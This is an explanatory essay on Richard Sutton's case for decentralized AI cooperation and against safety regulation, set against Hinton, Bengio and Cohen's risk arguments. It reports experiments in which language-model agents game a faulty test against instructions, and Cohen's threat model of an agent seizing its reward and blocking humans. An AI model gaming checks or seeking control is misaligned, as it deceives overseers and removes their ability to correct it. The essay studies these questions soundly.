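# Richard Sutton's Case for Decentralized AI and Against Centralized Control

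## Who Richard Sutton is and what he is arguing against

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward signal. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor. Since 2023 he has also argued publicly about how people should live with AI. He favors what he calls decentralized cooperation, in which people and AI systems with different goals deal with one another for mutual benefit and no single authority directs them. He argues against centralized control, in which an authority decides what others may do or build, and he considers most AI safety proposals to be a form of it. He also expects AI succession, the passing of power and resources from present-day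 humans to AI systems or to humans augmented by AI, and he thinks people should welcome it.

These views set him against Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in his field. They won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks and have both signed letters warning of the dangers of AI. In an interview with the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* (March 2025), Sutton said that "the concerns are overblown" and that he was disappointed in colleagues who encouraged them. He most feared that AI would become the scapegoat for the world's problems.

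Sutton came to Alberta in 2003 and is also chief scientific advisor of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). He led DeepMind's laboratory in Edmonton until Google's parent company closed it in 2023. That September, he partnered with Keen Technologies, the startup of the video-game programmer John Carmack (Snyder, 2023, *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’*). He left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They aim to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

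In 2023 Sutton co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, a nonprofit that gives all its results away. He told an audience at the National University of Singapore that no country could therefore "dominate and control this research output", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Oak Lab is a for-profit company, but Sutton called the two complementary in a press interview published in 金's *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026). He said that spreading knowledge of the frontier lowers the risk of misuse, but that some core techniques need temporary patent protection to pay for the research.

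### Reward and the question of goals

An agent, in this field, is any system, human or artificial, that perceives its surroundings and acts to reach goals. Take a chess program. Its surroundings are the board and the opponent, its goal is to win, and its reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Nobody shows it the right moves. It tries moves and keeps to those that lead to more reward. The difficulty is that the reward arrives only at the end, long after the moves that earned it, and Sutton's best-known technique, temporal difference learning, deals with this delay. The program keeps an estimate V of its chance of winning from each position. Suppose V stands at 0.50, the program captures a bishop, and V for the new position is 0.65. The rise of 0.15 counts at once in favor of the capture, and the program becomes likelier to play such moves. It also corrects its earlier estimate by a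 small fraction α of the difference:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old position, s′ is the new one, and r is the reward received in between, which is 0 in the middle of a game. With α at 0.1, the estimate for the old position rises from 0.50 to 0.515. Over many games, the final results change the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

This procedure applies beyond chess. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the reward would be for a general agent, and Sutton replied that "the reward function is arbitrary". For a squirrel it might be nuts, and for animals generally it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He would add some reward for coming to understand one's environment. In 2004 he had proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing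 the expected sum of a single number received over time.

In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha describes a 2023 session in Toronto at which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the hypothesis to people. One of their examples was that someone who likes pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it. Motivation is involuntary, and the agent does not choose the rewards behind it. Sutton and Haas disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and about recognizing AI agents as individuals.

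If an agent does not choose its reward, something else must supply it. Evolution did this for the squirrel, but a person has to choose the number for an artificial agent, and the mathematics does not determine which number to choose. A researcher who has spent four decades on such agents, as Sutton has, therefore faces the question of what AI should want well before any question of policy. Sutton raised it at the same Toronto conference. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton challenged the assumption that an AI system's goals should always mirror human ones and asked who had the authority to define those goals.

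### What Hinton and Bengio fear

Hinton starts from the same goal-seeking agent but argues that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. By early 2024, in remarks that the Ottawa Business Journal carried, he was saying that a system smarter than people will set itself subgoals to work efficiently, and that gaining power is a subgoal that serves almost any purpose: "if you want to get anything done, get more power". A system with a goal and enough ability could therefore seek power without any malice. If systems much more intelligent than people sought control, they could take it and nobody could stop them. Hinton concluded that researchers must find a way to keep such systems from ever wanting control.

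In the March 2026 talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) directs the argument at Sutton's own method, reinforcement learning. Developers train a reinforcement learning agent to maximize its long-term reward. The surest way to do that is to control the reward, and complete control requires blocking the humans who could change it. The chess program poses no such danger because it can only move pieces, but an agent able to act in the wider world might find that it gets more reward by seizing control of the reward than by doing its task well. The argument applies only if the agent can seize control with confidence, so Cohen's warning concerns very capable systems.

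Cohen also lists remedies. Developers can make an agent pessimistic, so that it avoids actions that might turn out badly. They can also have it imitate humans, or make it myopic, so that it pursues only near-term reward. All of these seem to reduce capability, which puts developers who adopt them at a disadvantage against those who do not. Cohen infers that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom, a conclusion Sutton would recognize as a call for centralized control.

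Bengio would rather not build goal-seeking agents. He leads LawZero, a nonprofit whose main project is Scientist AI. RBC's *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, a 2026 podcast interview, covers his concerns about safety and control as AI systems move from answering questions to influencing decisions. RBC summarizes Scientist AI as a system that would understand, evaluate and oversee without pursuing goals of its own. A system with no goals has no need for subgoals, so this design would remove the first step of Hinton's argument. Sutton's disagreement with this approach extends to the definition of intelligence. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that anything without one is merely "a behaving system". By that standard Scientist AI would not be intelligent, though it could be useful.

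The effort to prevent such outcomes is generally called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people intend or value. Its most ambitious aim is what Hinton asks for, a very capable system that does not want to take over. It also has everyday aims, including making systems that decide ethically and that people can trust and hold to account.

Sutton agrees with those who fear AI on more points than his remark about "doomers" suggests. He expects superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, and expects power to go to whoever has it. He disagrees with Hinton about whether that would be a disaster and whether anyone should try to prevent it.

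### Why Sutton doubts language models

Most of the current alarm concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from large amounts of human text to predict the next word or part of a word. Sutton does not think they lead to full intelligence. Patel argued that they do have a goal, which is to predict the next word. Sutton answered that this is not a goal, because the next word arrives whatever the model predicts, so the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he said, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to check itself against during a conversation. A reinforcement learning agent always has such a check, because it either receives reward or does not.

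Patel then pointed out that developers now apply reinforcement learning on top of language models, and that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Surely, he argued, that model had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded the point for mathematics, where the rules for getting from one step to the next are known in advance and the work resembles planning, but said that an agent in the physical world has to discover the consequences of its actions.

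His other argument comes from "The Bitter Lesson", his 2019 essay on the history of AI. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems, but general methods that exploit growing computing power kept outperforming those systems. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he told an MIT audience in May 2026 that language models resemble both kinds of system, since they scale with computation but rely on human writing, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

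The dispute narrowed somewhat in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a summer 2026 interview with Oak Lab's two founders, Sutton and Javed. Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and said they amount to 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. He objected that their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, never change once people start using the models. The interviewer countered that the makers of the coding tool Cursor do update an autocomplete model with data from its users. Javed accepted this as continual learning, though an inefficient kind that pools thousands of users and cannot adapt to one. He also thought developers could train a new language model from scratch with Oak Lab's methods and have it keep learning, a much milder position than calling the whole approach a dead end. Sutton's alternative,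 an architecture named OaK, for "options and knowledge", has not yet been demonstrated at large scale. He said at MIT that the reliable continual learning it requires does not exist.

Sutton's political argument is therefore about agents that have their own rewards and keep learning long after their makers release them. Cohen's warning applies especially to such agents. One of Cohen's remedies is to have AI imitate humans, which is the feature of language models that Sutton wants the field to leave behind.

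In March 2025 Sutton told BetaKit there was a one-in-four chance that someone would create human-like intelligence by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. His estimate has hardly changed since. In July 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that the industry's median estimate was 2040, give or take a decade or two. In a talk the same day, he said it might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*).

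AI has advanced since the forecast. AlphaProof, which Sutton cites as a success of learning from experience, reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and language models reached gold in the summer of 2025. Sutton's exception for mathematics covers both results. Programming is harder for him to dismiss, because a program can usually be written in many ways and some are much better than others. Patel told him that coding agents were getting better at finding the designs that developers prefer. Sutton replied that nothing in the training algorithm makes a model generalize well, and that researchers adjust the system until it does. One in four by 2030 looks cautious given what AI systems can now do, but the field has advanced less by Sutton's own test, which is whether a system's weights keep changing with its experience.

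### A case made in talks

Sutton has made his political case mostly in talks and interviews. No paper lays out the premises in order and answers objections, and his wording varies with the audience.

His later appearances in 2026 were largely technical and added little. 中国日报's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026) reports that, when asked about death at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, he said an AI dies when it stops running and revives when someone restores the power, and that people may one day rebuild human minds digitally after death. In the Oak Lab interview, an investor asked whether success would make humans irrelevant. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton replied. He and Javed expect many minds built to one design, because the world holds too much for any single system to learn. Neither drew a political conclusion from this, and a mind that cannot learn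 everything might still dominate the others.

His main statements on politics and succession are these:

- June 2023, Toronto: the conference sessions on human values and on the reward hypothesis.
- 2023, Shanghai: a talk on AI succession.
- 2024: an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella.
- May 22, 2025, Edmonton: Sutton (2025), in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, a talk at Amii's annual conference. Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, reported its attack on pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power.
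- June 6, 2025, Singapore: the university lecture, with its claim that many calls for safety are calls for centralized control.
- September 11, 2025, Shanghai: a keynote in which, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he set out four tenets for realistic forecasting about AI.
- September 15, 2025, Heidelberg: remarks to journalists, in BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), that regulation is far too early.
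- September 2025: the Patel interview, with a four-step argument that succession is inevitable.
- February 10, 2026, Los Angeles: Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA whose abstract states in his own words that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people".

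## Why Sutton trusts cooperation between agents with different goals

Sutton compares AI agents to people, who mostly live together in peace even though they want different things. A baker and a customer, for example, can trade because one wants money and the other wants bread. In his Shanghai keynote of September 2025, Sutton said that economies depend on people with different goals and abilities working together, and that AI agents could coexist peacefully in the same way, as Wang (2025) reported in *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*.

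Sutton does not think cooperation happens by itself. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, in *外滩大会* (2025), he called cooperation humanity's greatest superpower, because people do it better than any other animal, and said that language and money help make it possible. He added that markets and governments both promote cooperation and punish those who disrupt it. Decentralized cooperation, as he uses the term, therefore allows for courts and police. He objects to centralized control, which is broader than a court punishing a breach of contract. His talks don't make clear at what point such enforcement would become centralized control.

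One objection to the economic comparison is that a system better than people at everything would have no reason to trade with them. In *Cooperation Is Emergent*, Henry (2026) answers a version of this objection about identical copies of one AI, arguing that trade requires scarcity, not different skills. A copy that is watching the power grid is not forecasting the weather, so even identical copies will divide the work. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence has a reason to leave some jobs to people. But people might not get a good price for their work, and a stronger party could still take what it could have paid for.

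Trade, as in the baker's shop, is also the easy case, and Sutton's position has to cover harder ones. Barfuss et al., in *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, define cooperation as acting together voluntarily toward a common interest even when selfish behavior looks more appealing to each individual. Fisheries are one of their examples, because each boat gains by catching more but all of them lose when the stock collapses.

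The usual alternative is to give every AI system the same purpose, normally a human one, to prevent conflict. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, Sutton told the Shanghai audience that decentralized cooperation was more sustainable and robust than a common purpose. (Wang describes the agents as cooperating "for a common purpose", which reverses the point and fits badly with Sutton's other talks.) Sutton said the push for shared goals came from distrust, an "us versus them" attitude that could hold back innovation.

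His doubts have some technical support. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes a game between two AI agents whose objectives are both very close to what their designers want but differ slightly from each other. The two agents can still reach the worst outcome. Aligning each system separately is therefore not enough, because the outcome also depends on how the systems interact. But the example also counts against Sutton, because a slight difference in goals was enough to cause the failure, and he is content with much larger differences.

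In Sutton's view, agents with different goals cooperate because of their surroundings. He said in Singapore that people should leave AI systems as they are and "change the world in which they live", according to NUS. People who grow up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, and he expects the same of AI. This view fits reinforcement learning, where researchers can alter an agent's behavior by changing its reward or by changing which actions earn it. Sutton prefers to change which actions earn the reward. Simulations of learning agents partly support him. In DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, self-interested agents became more or less cooperative depending on their environment, but also on their cognitive capacity. An environment that makes cooperation rational for one agent may therefore fail to do so for a much more capable one.

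### The Toronto session

Sutton had made much of this case in Toronto on June 21, 2023, in an hour-long session listed as "Value alignment?" in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Schedule 2023* (2023). Gillian Hadfield, the institute's director, moderated, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, responded.

According to Rifat, Sutton began by calling it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He argued that people freely pursue different goals and still find common ground, and that AI agents with similar autonomy need not conflict with people or with one another. In his view, alignment between humans and AI does not have to be perfect, since people's values never match perfectly either. He asked researchers to think through the idea of letting AI set its own goals before dismissing it, and he considered the common belief that this would be catastrophic an unnecessary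 assumption.

He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which he thought should not have unrestricted autonomy. He suggested that in other contexts it might be right to regard AI systems more as citizens than as tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. Rifat records no test for deciding when a system has stopped being a tool. Most AI systems in use today would presumably still count as tools, as self-driving cars do.

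The comparison with citizens involves laws as well as freedom. Citizens choose their own goals, but a state can imprison those who break its laws. It can do so because any one citizen is far weaker than the state, which might not be true of a superintelligent citizen.

Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of what Sutton said, including that nobody has settled who should decide which values AI systems follow. He added that an economy committed to automation raises questions about what part human agency will play in it. He liked that Sutton described technology in ecological terms, but saw a tension between that and equating intelligence with dominance and power. He called the second view patriarchal and thought it distorted the debate about existential risk, in which people talk about smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He said "there's virtually zero instances of that in the historical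 record". Sutton agreed and said he was trying to find approaches that avoid dominance.

The historical record is less reassuring. Hunters had wiped out Steller's sea cow, a large relative of the manatee, by about 1768, some 27 years after Europeans first encountered it. They killed the animals for meat and had no interest in dominating them. Hinton and Cohen describe a similar danger, in which a machine harms people while pursuing another goal.

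The panel discussed corporations and governments, which are already larger and more powerful than any individual. Its members agreed on the need to move beyond dominance hierarchies. They also agreed that history has had unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can change how a technology turns out.

### Reefs, jungles and nations

In Heidelberg in September 2025, Sutton compared a world without dominance to a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none completely dominates the rest. He told journalists that he would be happy to live in such a world, and said that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control. According to BTA, he thought nations already live in roughly that kind of world, since no single nation dominates all the others.

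Biologists use frequency-dependent selection to explain why reefs and jungles keep their variety. Millidge described it in San Diego in December 2025, in the talk recorded in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. When one species thrives and multiplies, the others gain more from evolving ways to counter it. Its advantage shrinks, species with unrelated strategies do better, and the system moves toward a balance of many species with different strengths. Millidge compared this to coalition politics, in which people band together against anyone who is taking over.

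But reefs and jungles also depend on predation. A fish on a healthy reef is always at risk of being eaten, and the balance among species doesn't protect it. That balance doesn't protect any particular species either, since others fill the gap when one dies out. At most, Sutton's model shows that competition can prevent a single winner. It doesn't show whether people will be among the survivors, which is what they want to know when they ask whether they will be safe alongside AI.

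The balance also depends on speed. Humans learn new methods within a lifetime, but other species need many generations to evolve a response. The sea cow had no time to adapt, and no coalition of animals has yet limited human expansion. A superintelligence that learned faster than human institutions could respond would have the same advantage over people.

The comparison with nations has a similar weakness. No country rules all the others, but strong countries have conquered weak ones throughout history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* notes that scholars of international politics model such failures of cooperation with simple games. One of those games shows more exactly when cooperation is rational.

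### A test with a simple game

This example is an illustration, not Sutton's own argument. Two agents meet repeatedly, and in each round each agent either cooperates or tries to exploit the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If one exploits a partner who cooperates, the exploiter gets 5 and the partner gets 0. If both try to exploit, they end up in conflict and each gets 1.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents meet only once, each scores more by exploiting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or exploits (1 instead of 0). Mutual conflict is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

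Repeated meetings change the calculation. Suppose that any betrayal leads to permanent conflict, and let w be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. A low w can mean that the agent is impatient, or that it may never meet this partner again. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Betraying the partner now is worth 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation holds if

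3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At exactly 0.5, both courses are worth 6. Above that, an entirely selfish agent does best by cooperating, even with no authority over it and no goal in common with its partner. So far the game supports Sutton. Henry recalls a well-known case of the same effect, a 1980 tournament in which Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was the simplest entry, which cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move.

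These agents are equally strong, however. Suppose one of them becomes powerful enough to get more from a conflict, while everything else stays the same. The table shows the results for that agent.

| Its payoff per round in conflict | Lowest weight at which it cooperates | Value of cooperating at w = 0.9 | Value of betraying at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 27.5 |
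| 3.5 | none | 30 | 36.5 |

If the stronger agent gets 2.5 from conflict, it still cooperates as long as it cares enough about the future. If it gets 3.5, which is more than the 3 it gets from cooperating, it won't cooperate however much it cares about the future, even if the weaker agent wants peace. Looking further ahead then makes betrayal even more attractive. Unequal power ended cooperation in this game, while different goals did not. This is a serious problem for Sutton, who expects AI systems to become much more capable than people and to gain power as a result.

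Outsiders could restore cooperation by penalizing conflict. If a penalty of 1.5 per round lowered the stronger agent's payoff from conflict from 3.5 to 2, that agent would cooperate at any weight of about 0.67 or more. A court could impose the penalty, and so could a group of rival powers that defended the weaker agent. Barfuss et al. list outside authorities among the established ways of sustaining cooperation. Henry points to Elinor Ostrom's research on mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. People there managed shared resources for centuries under rules that they made and policed themselves. These examples support Sutton's case because no central authority was in charge, but presumably no household in such a village was strong enough to defy all the others together.

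Reputation can also make cooperation possible. Suppose the stronger agent also deals with a third agent as strong as itself, which will turn to conflict if the stronger agent betrays anyone. If the stronger agent cooperates with both partners, it earns 6 per round. If it betrays both at once, it earns 10 in that round and 4.5 per round afterward (3.5 from the weak partner and 1 from the strong one). Cooperation is possible again at a weight of about 0.73 or higher.

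The result depends on the third agent being willing to lose 2 per round to punish a wrong done to somebody else, and it might prefer to ignore the wrong. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses this possibility in reply to a Foresight Institute book, *Gaming the Future*, which predicts that a variety of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that such systems might cooperate with one another well enough to act as one. Their dealings with one another could then be voluntary and balanced, as Sutton hopes, while people faced something like a government that nobody could check.

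### Evidence from groups of AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents that can see one another's work. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed, or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

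The agents' surroundings made a very large difference to how often they cheated, as Sutton would predict. Vaid used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, for most of the experiments. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Once the record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

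Honest agents with no special authority could also restrain the others. When the record contained one cheater and did not show whether the cheat had passed, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one permanent cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposed group, 30% of agents were cheating if the planted honest agents kept silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

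Other results are worse for Sutton's argument. Among agents who were warned against cheating, 82% cheated after the software had accepted a cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. Agents in a team get better results by building on one another's work, but this also spread the cheating. Stricter checking gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

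The models also behaved differently in the same surroundings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%. The difference therefore came from the AI, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's advice to change the world and not the AI. Vaid thinks alignment training may partly explain the difference, but he tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

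Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw a related failure in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026). As Vaid describes the study, some agents were willing to cooperate against a cheat and reported it to the whole group, but they had no enforcement tools to stop it from spreading.

None of this tests Sutton's central case directly. Vaid's agents were equally strong and all had the same kind of task, so the experiments concern how habits spread rather than how rivals with different goals reach agreement. The agents were also language models with fixed weights, which Sutton does not think have real goals. The results are most relevant to his idea of changing the environment, because someone has to change it. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work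 is accepted. Both measures require someone to run the system. He also suggests letting honest agents reverse an acceptance, so that the agents themselves would do some of the enforcement.

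## Why Sutton opposes AI safety regulation

Sutton does not want governments to decide which AI work is acceptable. Hemmadi reported that in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton named pauses in development, safety requirements and limits on computing power as examples of centralized control. He said fear was behind them and compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs, which he regards as ways of controlling populations. In the abstract of his UCLA talk nine months later, he rejected "centralized control based on fear/safety" for both AI and people.

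The slash in that phrase joins fear, which is a feeling about a danger, with safety, which depends on whether the danger is real. Cities adopted fire codes partly because people were afraid of fire, and the codes were still a good idea. To show that a safety rule is a mistake, Sutton has to show that the danger is small or that the rule does more harm than good.

### Controlling people and controlling AI

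Sutton's comparison of AI regulation to controls on speech and trade works best when applied to the people who build AI. A limit on computing power interferes with trade between a willing buyer and seller, as a tariff does, and a ban on publishing a model restricts what researchers can share with one another. Anyone who distrusts governments to regulate speech and trade has some reason to distrust them to regulate AI development too.

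The comparison is weaker for the harm that the rules aim to prevent. Words do most of their damage through listeners, who can ignore them, whereas an AI agent that can run commands on a computer can cause damage directly. Rules for machinery or medicines are a closer match, and few people see those as attempts to control a population.

The comparison with a citizen fails for the AI system itself. A citizen has opinions before a government censors them, and can complain or move away. Developers choose an AI system's reward and training data, test it in as many situations as they like, and restore an earlier copy if they dislike the result. No government has that much control over a person. If central control over minds is wrong, the companies that train AI are the clearest offenders, and defeating regulation would leave their control in place.

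Sutton could answer that he objects to both, since he has said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. But Rifat reported that in Toronto he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, so he accepts that some machines need limits. He could consistently support rules for particular products while opposing limits on research and computing power. In Edmonton, however, he did not make that distinction, and he listed safety requirements with everything else.

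### Who would gain the power

According to NUS, Sutton warned in Singapore that central authorities may abuse their power and turn authoritarian, or may bring "a sort of sclerotic friction" into people's lives. The usual remedy for abuse, dividing power among courts, agencies and legislatures, adds to this friction because it slows decisions.

In Heidelberg, a journalist asked Sutton about a proposed United Nations framework for artificial general intelligence. "Who is in control?" he replied, according to BTA. He said it would be some government, perhaps that of the United States, and perhaps Donald Trump. He thought that people mostly want control over their own lives, and that the fear of being controlled makes them try to take control they never had.

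One can ask the same question of any particular law by looking at who could block what. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* in the magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

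Several states have passed much narrower laws. New York and California require developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and manage serious risks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has added outside audits (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

| Measure | Main requirements | Who gains what power |
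|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill, not law) | No superintelligent or "precursor" systems, and a pause on advanced development | The federal government could stop a project outright |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | The state and the public get information, and employees can speak up |
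| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The state gets information and can impose fines |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Outside auditors can examine a developer |

Sutton's description fits the federal bill well. Somebody would have to decide which traits count as precursors and check that no data center was training a system with those traits. If Oak Lab's agent worked as he hopes, it might be illegal under the bill.

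Sutton's argument fits the state laws badly. Their disclosure and audit rules do not require a developer to get approval before building a model. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and its law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Whistleblower protections stop a company from silencing its staff, which is close to the opposite of restricting speech.

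Disclosure also suits Sutton's reasons for wanting openness. In Singapore, the moderator, Bryan Low, pointed out that some people want AI developed behind closed doors for safety reasons. Sutton told the audience in reply that many calls for safety are calls for centralized control. A law that makes the largest companies publish their safety plans works against developing AI in secret.

Regulation can still favor large companies. Amir Hajian of the Toronto company Arteria AI told the Canadian news site The Logic that he feared strict safety rules would protect the leading companies from competition, because smaller firms could not afford to comply (Brownell, 2023, *Doom, Inc*). New York's revenue threshold largely addresses that concern. A pause could let smaller companies catch up if it stopped all the leading ones, but if it stopped only some of them, the other leaders would pull further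 ahead.

Sutton's best reply is that modest laws expand over time. An agency that starts by collecting reports may later ask for the power to approve models. California's disclosure rules took effect in January 2026, Illinois added audit requirements in July, and Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in September. The ban has not passed, and this sequence doesn't show that one law led to the next, but the worry is reasonable.

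There is also a middle way between a single regulator and none. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues against activists who want communities to run their own small AI models, not against Sutton. The institute would rather make AI companies answer to many separate bodies. For example, a medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, a malpractice insurer could charge those practices more, and a public buyer could refuse the product. None of these bodies could halt AI development alone.

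Even so, the institute thinks that states need to coordinate on the security of the most advanced models and on thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities. It points to the Spanish irrigation systems that Ostrom studied, where local associations divide the water in each canal but a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities. Sutton might accept such a tribunal. In his Shanghai keynote, he said that people should work to institutionalize cooperation, according to Xinmin Evening News (2025). He has not explained which institutions he would allow for AI.

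### How AI could concentrate power without regulation

Sutton worries about governments taking too much power, but some economists think AI could concentrate power in companies even if governments did nothing. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because no planner can know what people on the spot know, such as which truck is half empty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for decentralization. They are responding to Hayek, but their objection also applies to Sutton's example of an economy that thrives on different goals and abilities.

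Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. It compares how much each manager gains from extra effort, such as learning what the neighborhood likes, when headquarters owns the cafés and when the managers do. Let V be the value of that extra effort when all three parties work together, and v its value when one manager works with headquarters and only that manager's café is involved. The number λ shows how many times more the effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. The number α is the share of v that the manager could earn without headquarters. Each party receives its average contribution to the groups that could form, which gives the manager these returns:

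Headquarters owns the cafés: V/3 + λv/6

The managers own the cafés: V/3 + v/6 + αv/2

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could earn half of v alone, α is 0.5, so coordination has to make the effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If the manager could earn only a tenth of v alone, the threshold is 1.3 times. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even below these thresholds.

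Hayek's argument applies when only the manager knows the neighborhood. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a second café without that café's manager, so λ is in effect 1 in the first formula and local ownership is better. AI changes this by turning what managers know into data that headquarters can store and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Walmart, where machine learning on detailed sales data can now give distant executives an advantage over a local shopkeeper. AI also lets headquarters process far more information than any human executive could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this.

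Sutton can reasonably reply that his agents would keep learning on the job, so new local knowledge would keep appearing, and he expects no single system to learn everything. But a company can copy what an agent has learned at almost no cost, which it can't do with a café manager's experience. A café chain could therefore have its agents learn in every neighborhood and still make all the decisions at headquarters.

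Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme version, which he calls a tail risk. An AI company can sell the same service anywhere in the world, and other businesses will need that service for much of their thinking work. In his scenario, competing governments give AI companies a separate, favorable legal regime. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, and governments then bring the AI companies into the security state because their technology has military uses. This ends in the kind of authoritarian center that Sutton fears, but it begins with governments favoring AI companies.

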